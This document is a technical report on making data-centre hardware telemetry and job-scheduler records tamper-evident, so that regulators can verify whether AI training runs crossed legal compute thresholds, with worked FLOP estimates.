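# Tamper-evident logs of hardware and workloads for verifying AI training compute

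## What would a record of training compute have to show?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws now attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a set threshold, and some proposed international agreements would cap it. Anyone enforcing such a rule needs a way to check how much compute was used. Data centres already record much of the information needed. Small management computers on the server boards record which components a server contains and how much power it draws, and scheduling software records which chips it assigned to each job. The proposal is to make these records tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect any later change, so that an outside party can rely on them.

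Suppose a developer tells a regulator that no training run in its data centre exceeded 10^26 operations last quarter. The regulator cannot check this by walking through the building, because busy chips look much the same whatever they are computing. The developer also cannot prove it by documenting small training runs, because no number of those records would rule out a large run that went unrecorded.

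### Operations, chips and clusters

The operations are usually floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition than engineers do. As quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", so on a literal reading even storing a number might count. California's statute also counts integer operations. Two people counting honestly could therefore reach somewhat different totals for the same run.

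Developers train large models on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. A server is a computer, typically with several AI chips and an ordinary processor. A rack is a cabinet of servers and their supporting equipment. A cluster is a large group of servers on a network fast enough for the chips to work on one job together. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described large runs as using hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, gave more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example of what frontier developers use.

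Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. Performing 10^26 operations then takes at least about 28 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip allocated for one hour. A 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours, so a data centre with fewer than about 12,900 of these chips could not perform 10^26 operations in a quarter even at peak speed. For such a site, a trustworthy inventory would be enough to settle the developer's claim. Real training reaches only a fraction of peak speed, called the utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for the full quarter. The largest sites have well over that number, so for them the regulator also has to know what the chips did.

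### Why rules use compute, and where the thresholds stand

Regulators would presumably prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but capabilities are hard to measure and may only become apparent after training. Compute is a proxy with some practical advantages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three from the literature: training needs physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power and that others can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Compute is also partly predictable. According to Pinsent Masons, the recitals of the AI Act assume that a provider knows in advance that it will cross the compute threshold, because large training runs take considerable planning.

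EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text consolidated to July 2026). The state laws in California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's RAISE Act covers the same models as California's law; the original bill also had a test of $100 million in compute costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of October 2026 only California's is in force.

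Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report computing clusters they hosted with capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. A rule about capacity is much easier to check than one about training runs, because capacity depends on what equipment is present and how it connects, while checking a training run requires a record of what the equipment did over time.

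There are reasonable doubts about compute as a proxy. Shavit concedes that extrapolations from compute do not reliably predict a model's capabilities. Fixed thresholds also become outdated because, by Ansari's account, the compute behind frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were about to pass the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to moving it. A regulator who accepts these objections to the threshold's level and predictive value still has to check a model's training compute for as long as the rule uses it.

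The developer's quarterly claim covers less than these laws count. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to AGORA's unofficial archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU figure is cumulative too. A developer who uses 4 × 10^25 operations on one model in each of three successive quarters can truthfully make the claim every quarter and still end up with a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Splitting the work between two data centres has a similar effect. A verifier would therefore have to combine the quarterly record for one site with the records for other quarters and other sites.

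### The gap that self-reporting leaves

Developers currently report their own training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate it either by tracking chip use or by calculating from the model's architecture. Providers must document the method and keep the error within 30 per cent, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That tolerance is sensible for an honest estimate, but it is a problem near a threshold. If the true total can be 30 per cent above the estimate, a developer that reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^26, which would exceed a threshold of 10^26.

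The larger difficulty is that nobody outside the company can redo the calculation. Ansari found that none of the EU, US and UK arrangements has an independent technical means of confirming that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. California's legislature seems to have noticed the problem. Its law directs the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends updates to the definitions, to aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", but it provides no method of verification.

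Logs might narrow the gap because they contain the inputs to the sum. A regulator given only a total, such as 8 × 10^25 operations, has no data to check it against. With a list of chips, the hours each job held them and readings of how heavily the chips were used, the regulator can recompute the total and check whether the inputs are consistent. To report a false total, a developer would then have to falsify inputs consistently across thousands of machines. That is more work and leaves more room for mistakes, but it is still possible, particularly for a company that controls every machine involved.

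### Who makes the claim and who checks it

Shavit uses two terms from cryptography for the parties. The prover makes a claim about how it used its chips, and the verifier checks that claim. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body. A third role is the operator, the organisation that runs the data centre and controls its machines. A developer with its own data centre is both prover and operator. When a developer rents chips instead, the cloud company is the operator and holds records that could contradict the developer's claim. This helps the verifier somewhat, although the cloud company has a commercial incentive to keep a large customer satisfied.

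Shavit also assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption suits tamper-evident records, which make cheating visible but do not stop a prover who is content to be caught. The verifier must also work without model weights, training data or code, because developers will not hand these over to prove a claim about compute. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, treat privacy as a requirement for any such scheme and warn that some designs could become tools for far-reaching monitoring of chips. They suggest limiting the scheme to data that the prover volunteers, without remote control by the regulator.

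### Four things the record must establish

The developer's claim breaks into four parts, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Which chips exist. The verifier needs a list of the AI chips at the site, with identities that the operator cannot easily copy or reassign. An operator with 50,000 chips who declares 30,000 can run anything on the rest.
2. What state they were in. A chip may be switched off, under repair, idle or working hard, and it may or may not have a fast connection to the others. The state also includes its firmware, the low-level software built into the device, because the firmware produces many of the readings.
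3. Which job held them, and when. This is workload allocation, the assignment of a job to particular chips for a particular period. It ties chip-hours to a training run and separates training from other work, such as serving a finished model to customers.
4. That nothing is missing. The list has to cover all the chips, all the hours and all the jobs.

The last part is needed to show that a forbidden run did not happen. In Shavit's scheme, a prover does this partly by proving which runs did happen, so that no compute is left for another. O'Gara and colleagues similarly point out that a developer can cheat by reporting selectively, even if each report is accurate, unless the verifier knows how the cluster was set up and which devices belonged to it.

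A record can show that "nothing is missing" without accounting for every chip-hour. Suppose the site has 50,000 of the round-number chips described above, which makes 108 million chip-hours in the quarter, and the records account for 105 million of them. The remaining 3 million could have produced at most about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is far too few for a secret run of 10^26 but could have added to a declared one. That would be enough to push the largest declared run past the threshold if it stood at 9.5 × 10^25, but not if it stood at 8 × 10^25. How complete the record has to be depends on how close the declared runs come to the threshold. The calculation assumes that the inventory is correct and that the operator described the declared jobs accurately.

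### Authenticity, integrity, completeness and truth

A record can fail in four separate ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

- Authenticity means that the record came from the device or person it names. It fails if an employee types up a power log on a laptop and presents it as the output of a rack's hardware.
- Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since its creation. It fails if someone goes back to March and edits 8,000 chips to 800.
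- Completeness means that everything the record should contain is there. It fails if the operator hands over genuine, unedited logs for forty racks and keeps quiet about the forty-first.
- Truth means that the contents match what happened. It fails if a user labels a training job "customer service" when submitting it, and the scheduler faithfully logs the label.

Cryptography is good at the first two. The basic tool for integrity is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. If the verifier received the string in March, the operator cannot swap the file in June without being detected. The verifier does not need to see the file in March, which helps with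 confidentiality. Reuel and colleagues describe a chip that returns only a hash of a computation's inputs and outputs, so the operator can keep the data private and later show that it holds the data behind the hash.

Digital signatures are used to establish authenticity. A device generates a pair of linked numbers called keys, keeps the private one secret and shares the public one. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme for chips, the verifier obtains the public key before any measurement takes place. The chip then signs each measurement with its private key, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip and matches that exact measurement. The check only shows that someone with access to the private key signed the data. If an attacker extracts the key, or corrupts the meter that sends readings to the signing hardware, false readings will have valid signatures.

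Neither tool does much to show that a record is complete or true. A hash of the logs from thirty racks is equally valid whether the building holds thirty racks or forty. Evidence of completeness and truth has to come from comparing the inventory with purchase records or a physical count, job labels with the behaviour of the chips, and reported activity with electricity use.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

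Shavit's design is the closest to a complete one published so far. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and, for each snapshot, check with the developer that retraining from the transcript would have produced those weights. Tracking chips through the supply chain would stop anyone from building up an undeclared stock. Shavit presents this as a high-level design and leaves its open problems for others to solve. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and the design would miss runs small enough to fit on unmonitored chips.

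Records at the level of racks and clusters are far more routine. Cloud companies already collect hardware configuration, chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing and other business purposes, according to Ansari, who rates this source as deployable now but says that on-chip meters that count operations still need research and development. Ansari's main reservation is that the records are incomplete, since each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out privately run data centres. O'Gara and colleagues say that management software already gives operators detailed information about a cluster, but they doubt that a regulator could rely on it without making tampering easy. Reuel and colleagues list verifying which chips trained a model, and for how long, as an open problem.

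A log built on rack management would take readings from the management controllers on server boards, often through a standard interface called Redfish, join them to job records, and seal the result for an outside verifier. No published end-to-end design appears to do this. The components exist separately, and engineers use most of them every day for other purposes. The assembled system is a proposal, and nobody seems to have demonstrated it against an operator who was trying to cheat.

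## What can a rack's management hardware observe?

A server board has a small management computer, called a baseboard management controller (BMC), with its own processor, firmware and network connection. It keeps running when the server's operating system has crashed or the main processors are off. Operators use it to read sensors, install firmware and restart machines remotely.

Engineers call this out-of-band management because the readings and commands travel on a separate path from the customer's work. In-band tools run on the server's operating system. A company that rents a whole server usually controls its operating system but not its BMC, so out-of-band readings offer some protection against a dishonest tenant. They offer much less protection against a dishonest operator, who controls both.

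### One reading, from the chip to a database

A reading passes through several devices before anyone outside the server can use it. *Out-of-band telemetry on Arm Neoverse based servers*, by El-Haj-Mahmoud of Arm and Lewis of Insyde Software, traces that path for a server processor. Arm designs processors, and Insyde makes server firmware.

1. Sensors inside the chip measure temperature, voltage and activity. Monitoring circuits schedule the sampling and write the samples to memory.
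2. A small control processor on the same chip reads the samples and passes them, through shared memory, to another small processor that handles management traffic.
3. The management processor sends the readings to the BMC using a pair of standards. MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol) delivers messages between components and works over several kinds of wiring. PLDM (Platform Level Data Model) defines what the messages mean, for instance that a certain number is a temperature from a certain sensor.
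4. The BMC publishes the readings on the management network through Redfish.
5. A collection program on another machine receives the readings and stores them in a database, from which the operator draws charts.

Arm and Insyde built this proof of concept on simulated hardware. It shows that the standards work together, but not how accurate the readings would be in a real data centre.

AI chips, which NVIDIA and others call GPUs, often add another layer of management hardware. In the version 0.5 specification *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google expect a board that holds several AI chips to have its own management controller. That controller offers most of its data through Redfish and sends urgent readings, such as power and temperature, to the server's BMC over a direct connection. For AI chips on separate plug-in cards,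 the specification requires temperature, power and health sensors that a controller can reliably read once a second. A related protocol, SPDM, lets the controller check a device's identity and firmware.

Reading each chip's power once a second at a site with 50,000 chips would produce about 4.3 billion readings a day, or nearly 400 billion in a quarter.

Faulty or malicious firmware at any stage could change or drop a number. The Arm design would help a verifier here because the BMC forwards files of dense data, such as long series of samples, without interpreting them. The collector should therefore receive exactly what the chip's management processor wrote. When a BMC instead converts readings into Redfish fields, the collector receives a new record and has no original to compare it with. The BMC's firmware could still alter a forwarded file, but a signature made on the chip could be forwarded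 with the file and expose the change. The published prototype does not appear to include such a signature.

### What a Redfish record contains

Redfish, from the industry standards body DMTF, has largely replaced IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), an older standard in which programs exchange compact binary messages with the BMC. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, labels its IPMI specifications "legacy" in *Hardware Management/SpecsAndDesigns*. But Blocker and colleagues still require each AI card to carry a small memory chip that stores the card's maker, part number and serial number in an IPMI format.

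With Redfish, a client program sends a web request to an address on the BMC and receives text containing named fields. The values below are invented, but the layout follows the description in NVIDIA's *Redfish API* for its B200 servers.

```json
{
  "@odata.id": "/redfish/v1/Systems/HGX_Baseboard_0/Processors/GPU_2/EnvironmentMetrics",
  "PowerWatts": { "Reading": 688.4 },
  "EnergykWh": { "Reading": 1431.70 },
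  "TemperatureCelsius": { "Reading": 61.5 },
  "PowerLimitWatts": {
    "SetPoint": 700,
    "AllowableMin": 200,
    "AllowableMax": 1000
  }
}
```

The power figure describes one instant, while the energy figure is a running total, which is more useful for compute accounting because it covers the time between readings. If the total is 1,432.38 kWh an hour later, the chip has used 0.68 kWh, an average of 680 watts. The client can calculate this without taking any readings in between, provided the counter has not been reset to zero.

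The record has no timestamp and does not identify the chip. "GPU_2" is a position on the board, so the label stays the same if a technician replaces the chip. The collector has to add the time, and the verifier has to match the position to a serial number from the inventory. The sample response in NVIDIA's documentation gives a chip's running energy total as both 12,345.67 joules and 1.234 kWh, although 12,345.67 joules is only about 0.003 kWh. These are presumably placeholder values, but a real record with that mismatch would need an explanation, so someone should check the fields against each other.

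Redfish organises its data into resources, each with its own address. The ones a verifier would need most are these:

| Information | Redfish resource |
|---|---|
| Inventory | `/redfish/v1/Chassis`, `/redfish/v1/Systems` and the `Processors` list under each system |
| Firmware versions | `/redfish/v1/UpdateService/FirmwareInventory` |
| Power and temperature | `EnvironmentMetrics` under a processor or chassis; `Power` and `Thermal` on older designs |
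| Telemetry | `/redfish/v1/TelemetryService/MetricReports` |
| Event logs | `LogServices` under a system or manager, with individual entries below it |

Some of this information is better evidence than the rest. *OCP Profile for Server Platforms* (Leung, 2018) includes sample records in which a server has both a serial number and an asset tag, and it requires the asset tag to be writable by the customer. An operator could therefore give two machines the same tag in an inventory keyed to asset tags. Firmware lists can be long, which helps a verifier notice changes. An example in NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* shows 66 entries for a single B200 server. Event logs record events such as faults and restarts, but an administrator may be able to clear them.

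Redfish also lets software control the hardware. NVIDIA's power-management software logs in to the BMC with a username and password, receives a temporary token, and can then read a GPU's power draw and change its power limit. On the B200 in NVIDIA's example, the limit can be set from 200 to 1,000 watts. A lower limit can make a chip draw less power and work more slowly, so a verifier would need the history of the limits to interpret a power log. A verifier should probably have no account with control rights, which fits Reuel and colleagues' suggestion that the regulator should have no remote control over the chips.

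### Differences between vendors

Redfish standardises the general form of the data, but vendors implement it differently. Blocker and colleagues say that GPU management is not standardised. NVIDIA's products differ between generations. Its H100 servers provide average GPU power in a telemetry report, while its B200 servers provide an instantaneous reading for each GPU at a different address. The BMC's firmware version is listed under a different name for each of the H100, B200 and GB200. Lenovo's *GET* documents a GPU power resource that works only for NVIDIA GPUs in servers with AMD processors.

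A program that uses a rack's management hardware to count GPUs can get the wrong number, because vendors may represent the same server differently. *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules* (Raineri and Ramachandran, 2025) gives the example of a server with one ordinary processor and a board with two GPUs. One vendor might list the GPU board as a separate system, while another might include its GPUs in the main system's list of processors. A program that reads only the main system would find no GPUs on the first vendor's server and two on the second's. DMTF has published guidance on merging the lists, but a verifier would still have to check how each server model does this.

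Some manufacturers give the management controller a smaller role. Oxide's *RFD 88* describes this approach for the servers the company designs. The service processor, Oxide's equivalent of a BMC, monitors power and heat, while the server's main operating system handles the inventory and status of most devices. Oxide chose this division partly because better debugging tools are available for software on the main processor. This division makes the inventory depend on the operating system, so a verifier doesn't get the separation that an out-of-band record would provide.

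A verification system would need an adapter for each server model, and probably for each major firmware version. Mistakes in those adapters could make an honest operator look dishonest, or hide chips that should have been counted.

### Inside an NVL72 rack

The GB200 NVL72 and the newer GB300 NVL72 are NVIDIA systems that connect 72 GPUs closely enough for software to use them much like one large machine. Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows how the equipment fits into a rack:

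- Eighteen compute trays, which are flat servers. In the GB200 version, each has four GPUs and two ordinary processors.
- Nine NVLink switch trays. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and these trays carry the traffic between them.
- Six or eight power shelves, each of which can supply up to 33 kilowatts.
- Two management switches, which provide a separate out-of-band network for the compute trays and NVLink switch trays.

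The management switches connect the controllers but do not merge their records. According to Lenovo's *Management options*, every device in the rack has its own management interface. Each compute tray and each NVLink switch tray has a BMC, so a rack has at least 27. A site with 50,000 GPUs in such racks would have about 695 racks and nearly 19,000 BMCs, each with its own firmware to check and its own clock to synchronize.

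Power shelves measure the electricity they supply to the rack. If the compute trays report using much less power than the shelves supply, the operator has to explain the difference. Fans, switches and conversion losses will account for some of it, so the totals will never match exactly.

Software elsewhere in the data centre usually collects all this data. The manual for Mission Control, NVIDIA's cluster management software, lists metrics for GB200 racks from GPUs, power shelves, cooling equipment and Redfish. The operator's software therefore assembles the central record on the operator's machines. A verifier who receives only that record has to trust how it was assembled as well as the sensors.

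### What a rack manager centralises

A rack manager is a controller or service that collects data from the equipment in a rack and sends commands to it. It may do much less than the central recorder its name suggests.

Meta's version of the NVL72 has a rack management controller. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) describes it as a safety and orchestration device for liquid cooling. It controls the flow of coolant and responds to leaks, from a few drops at a joint to a leak affecting the whole rack. Its responses range from reporting the leak to shutting off power and coolant. The paper doesn't describe it as recording jobs, but its data could help check an operator's explanation for missing readings. If a tray's power readings stop for six hours and the operator blames a leak, the controller should have a matching record.

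Meta's design also shows why a rack can be the wrong unit when accounting for compute. The design spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks, so a record for one rack covers only half of the connected system. Meta also puts the BMC on a separate module and leaves out the management board in NVIDIA's reference design, so a verifier who had studied NVIDIA's standard rack would have to examine Meta's management hardware separately.

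OCP has worked on a common specification for rack managers since 2018. The Open Compute Project's *OpenRMC Design Specification v1.0.0* (2020) gives a fairly detailed list of what a rack manager should provide through Redfish:

- the position and details of each server in the rack
- power readings for the rack and for each server, including minimum, maximum and average consumption at the power-domain level
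- temperatures, and the health of processors and memory
- firmware versions for the rack manager, the power supplies and each server's BIOS and BMC (the BIOS is the firmware that starts the main processor)
- event logs

This would be a useful start for an inventory, but it has gaps that matter for AI. The list of capabilities includes ordinary processors and memory but not AI chips or their firmware. The specification requires an identifying number for each computer system but makes the serial number optional. It also has no function for recording which job a server was running.

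The Open Compute Project (OCP) has since marked the 2020 document obsolete, according to its *Hardware Management/Open RMC*. OCP now sets requirements mainly through profiles, which are machine-readable lists of the Redfish resources and fields that a product must provide. A test program checks the product against the profile. Passing the test shows that a field such as power consumption exists in the right form, but not that its value is correct.

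The Open Compute Project's *Manageability Profile Workstream* listed version 1.1.0 of the rack management profile as released by mid-2026. The profiles for GPU management (version 0.9.1), power shelves and rack power distribution were still drafts, so the common requirements were not yet final for the equipment that a compute verifier would care about most.

Rack managers are also becoming less tied to a particular device. The Open Compute Project's *OpenRMC* charter, revised in 2026, allows a rack manager to run as firmware on a dedicated controller, as an ordinary application, or in a container (a packaged program that is easy to move between machines). This suits operators who have hundreds of devices in a rack and need a backup when a controller fails. It makes a verifier's job harder, because the machine producing the records could change during the day.

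The charter excludes application management but includes plans for fault diagnosis that combines hardware readings with job data, so future rack managers may hold some information about workloads. The group is also considering a "fast lane" for high-volume readings, because ordinary Redfish requests add delay and overhead.

### Software on the server and the network

Operators get much of their information about GPUs from software on the server itself. NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, lets programs read data from the GPU's driver, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system. A command-line tool, nvidia-smi, shows administrators some of the same data. DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, collects more detailed readings across many GPUs. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes nvidia-smi as easy to use but limited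 in the data it gives, and DCGM as giving more and better data but requiring additional software.

DCGM is valuable because it reports activity inside the chip. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate measures for several number formats used by AI models. Each measure shows how much of the time the GPU's tensor cores, its specialised units for neural-network arithmetic, were active in that format. These measures are much closer to a count of operations than a power reading is.

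However, the readings are in-band, so someone with full control of the operating system could stop the collection program, replace it or feed it false numbers. On a rented server, that person may be the tenant, who may also be the developer making the claim.

Network data comes from separate tools, which depend on the type of network. The Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) monitors InfiniBand, a fast network that connects servers in many AI clusters. In its guide to choosing monitoring tools, NVIDIA recommends UFM for link health, error rates, congestion and routing, and suggests measures such as the amount of data each network port has sent. Ethernet networks use NetQ, and rack-scale NVLink systems need NMX. A verifier would therefore have to know which networks a site has before deciding whether its network records are complete.

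The table compares these sources. Its last column is inferred from who usually administers each system, without assuming that anyone has broken into the hardware.

| Source | What it can record | Interval | Who can alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller, through Redfish | Components, firmware versions, power, energy, temperature and faults | One second for required sensors on AI cards in OCP's version 0.5 specification; otherwise set by the client | The operator, by changing the BMC's firmware or the data after collection |
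| Rack manager | Rack inventory, power and health; on some systems, mainly cooling and leaks | Depends on the product and how often it collects data | The operator |
| DCGM and NVML | GPU activity, power, temperature and errors | Ten seconds by default in Omnia's setup | Anyone with full control of the server's operating system, and the operator |
| UFM | Network traffic, errors, congestion and routes | Set by the operator | Whoever runs the network, usually the operator |

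The ten-second figure comes from Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, which documents a toolkit that collects readings from NVIDIA and AMD chips. Other sites may choose a different interval.

In the Arm design, the server's operating system and the BMC can receive identical telemetry from the chip. If a tenant altered the operating system's copy, a verifier could detect the change by comparing it with the BMC's copy. Matching copies would not prove that the reading was right, because both come from the same sensor and on-chip firmware.

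Collection can also remove detail that a verifier might want. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability* describes a design in which a program on every server sends data to a central gateway, which can filter, sample and transform it. Fast storage keeps the data for one to two weeks and a long-term archive keeps it for months to years, so a check on the developer's quarterly claim would have to rely mostly on the archive. If the archive holds only hourly averages, they might be enough for estimating compute, but nobody can check how the operator calculated them once the original readings are gone.

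### Busy chips and unknown work

Management hardware can usually distinguish an idle chip from a busy one. NVIDIA's sample record for a B200 GPU shows a draw of about 64 watts against a limit of 700, which suggests that the chip was idle. A reading of 690 watts would show that the chip was working hard, but not whether it was training a language model, answering customers' questions or running a weather simulation.

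The main gap in the hardware record is what the chips calculated. Redfish has fields for watts, temperatures, versions and faults, but none of the resources described above records what calculation a chip performed. NVIDIA's Redfish interface includes a "workload power profile", but this is a group of numbered power settings that an administrator switches on to suit certain kinds of work. It records only the chosen setting, so an operator could choose a setting meant for one kind of work and run another, or leave all the profiles off.

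DCGM's "GPU utilization" reading can also mislead. Omnia defines it as the percentage of time during which at least one program routine was running on the GPU. A tiny routine that ran all hour would score 100 per cent while using very little of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The Kempner Institute also notes that the reading can stay high while the GPU is dealing with overhead. A compute estimate instead needs utilisation relative to peak speed.

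In an example from NVIDIA's guide, a training job has been running for three days when its throughput drops for six hours, although GPU utilization and queue times still look normal. The cause is one InfiniBand link with a rising error rate. Large training jobs divide the work among many GPUs that have to wait for each other, so one slow connection can slow the whole group. An estimate of total compute based on how long the GPUs were busy would therefore be too high.

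More detailed readings would narrow the possibilities. High tensor-core activity would make it unlikely that a chip was spending all its time on overhead, and UFM's traffic records could show that thousands of servers were exchanging data at the same time, as a large training job requires. But serving a large model also uses tensor cores and can involve many connected chips. Neither source identifies the model or shows when one job ended and the next began. To determine this, a verifier needs records from the scheduling software that assigned the chips.

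## How could job records and chip readings yield a compute total?

Scheduling software records who asked for chips, which machines each job received and how long it kept them. Slurm, an open-source scheduler from the company SchedMD, gives each job a number, holds it in a queue until enough machines are free and reserves them. Users can request GPUs per job, per server or per task, according to SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling*. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run cloud software, places pods (small groups of packaged programs) on servers with room for them. NVIDIA's Run:ai runs on top of Kubernetes and handles requests for GPUs.

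On NVL72 racks the scheduler also has to know which GPUs share an NVLink network, because a job spread across the wrong servers can run much more slowly. According to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*, every GPU in a rack reports the same "cluster UUID", and GPUs in the same partition of the rack's NVLink network also share a "clique ID". Slurm can use these partitions to keep a job's GPUs together. In Kubernetes, each job that spans several servers creates a temporary object called a ComputeDomain, which groups the connected servers the job is using. Kubernetes removes the object when the job ends, so a verifier who arrived at the end of the quarter would find it only if the operator had saved a copy.

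### From a job number to a list of chips

The verifier needs a row for every chip that each job used. One such row might look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 48213, submitted on 3 March at 09:12 | Scheduler |
| Chip | Serial number ending in 0417 | Inventory, looked up from the server's name and the GPU's position |
| Network | Cluster UUID of rack 31, clique 1 | Identifiers that the GPU reports |
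| Period | 3 March at 09:15 to 9 March at 22:40 | Scheduler |
| Energy | 107 kWh | Management controller, from two readings of the running total |

The period lasts 157.4 hours, so this row adds 157.4 chip-hours to the job. The chip drew an average of 680 watts, which suggests that it was busy throughout. Adding up the rows for job 48213 gives its total chip-hours, and the network identifiers show whether its chips had fast connections to each other.

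Slurm may not keep all the data for such a row. In *Ticket 6406*, an old support exchange, SchedMD says that the accounting database does not record which GPUs a job received, though newer versions may behave differently. A detailed query does show the GPUs, and SchedMD suggests that a script run at the end of each job might be able to save this information. According to SchedMD's *Ticket 12031* (2021), the database records even the number of GPUs only if an administrator has enabled this.

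Wickham (2020), in *Ticket 9275*, reported a job whose record listed 100 GPUs and 19 servers but did not show how many GPUs the job used on each server. This matters mainly when jobs share servers. A large training job normally takes whole servers, so the list of servers is enough to identify the chips. Records can also be wrong without anyone cheating. SchedMD's *Ticket 9159* (2020) describes a job record that listed one model of GPU on a server that contained another. A verifier who trusted that record would have used the wrong peak speed.

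### Where the join breaks

A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, and a cloud company may move it to a different physical server when it restarts. If a tenant runs its own copy of Slurm inside rented virtual machines, its job records list the virtual machines, and only the cloud company knows which servers they ran on. The verifier therefore needs records from both the tenant and the cloud company.

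The cloud company's half is probably more reliable. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data about the hardware they requested and the hours they used it. But a billing record may show only that a customer rented 2,000 servers for three months, without separating the jobs run on them.

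Restarts cause a different problem. Faults are likely to stop a long run on thousands of GPUs several times, and the developer then resumes it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. The scheduler may list the resumed run under the old job number or a new one. SchedMD's current manual allows for several records with the same number. An older version hosted by Debian says that a query for a job number returns only the latest record unless the user requests duplicates. A verifier who forgot to request them could mistake a 60-day run that restarted on day 50 for a ten-day run, and miss five-sixths of its chip-hours. If the restart has a new number, the scheduler may have no record connecting the two jobs. Hashes of the checkpoints could connect them, since the model state at the end of one job should match the state at the start of the next.

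Replacing a faulty GPU changes the serial number at a given position. If the verifier looks up positions in an inventory from the end of the quarter, it will attribute the old chip's work to the new one. The total chip-hours will be unaffected, but the energy total will jump at the replacement, and the old chip will disappear from the record even though somebody may repair it and use it elsewhere. The inventory therefore needs to include the dates each chip arrived and left.

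Perfectly joining the job records to the chip readings would establish which chips a job held and for how long. The verifier could then calculate the most compute the job could have used, but the join would not expose a false job label.

### A 60-day run on 9,216 GPUs

Suppose a developer trains one model on 128 NVL72 racks for 60 days. The racks hold 128 × 72 = 9,216 GPUs, and over 1,440 hours these provide about 13.3 million chip-hours. Assume that each GPU can perform at most 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The ceiling for the run is then:

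9,216 GPUs × 5,184,000 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A verifier would take the peak speed from the datasheet for the exact chip model. They would need to check which figure they are using, because manufacturers often print a second one, twice as high, that applies only when half of the AI model's weights are zero in a fixed pattern.

Heim and colleagues call an estimate of this kind a theoretical compute budget. In this case, it doesn't establish whether the run crossed the 10^26 threshold. The ceiling is above the threshold, but at 40 per cent utilisation the total is about 4.8 × 10^25, less than half the threshold. The run would need 84 per cent utilisation to cross it.

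An empirical budget replaces the assumed utilisation with readings from the hardware. DCGM's measures of tensor-core activity are probably the best of the readings in common use. Power is a weaker substitute because it does not rise in proportion to performance, although Heim and colleagues suggest that calibrating a particular device could improve the estimate. Slurm can store a GPU utilisation figure with each job, but Robertson (2024) could not find its units in the documentation (*Tracking GPU utilization with sacct*, a question to Slurm's user list). Another thread on the list, *Best Way to See GPUs in Use?*, describes a site that takes GPU counts from Slurm and performance readings from DCGM. That site already collects both kinds of data the calculation needs, though its Slurm export shows how many GPUs are in use on each server, not which ones.

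The developer's description of the model provides a second estimate. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model learns from. In the forward pass, the model processes a token with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out. For a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens, the total is:

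6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

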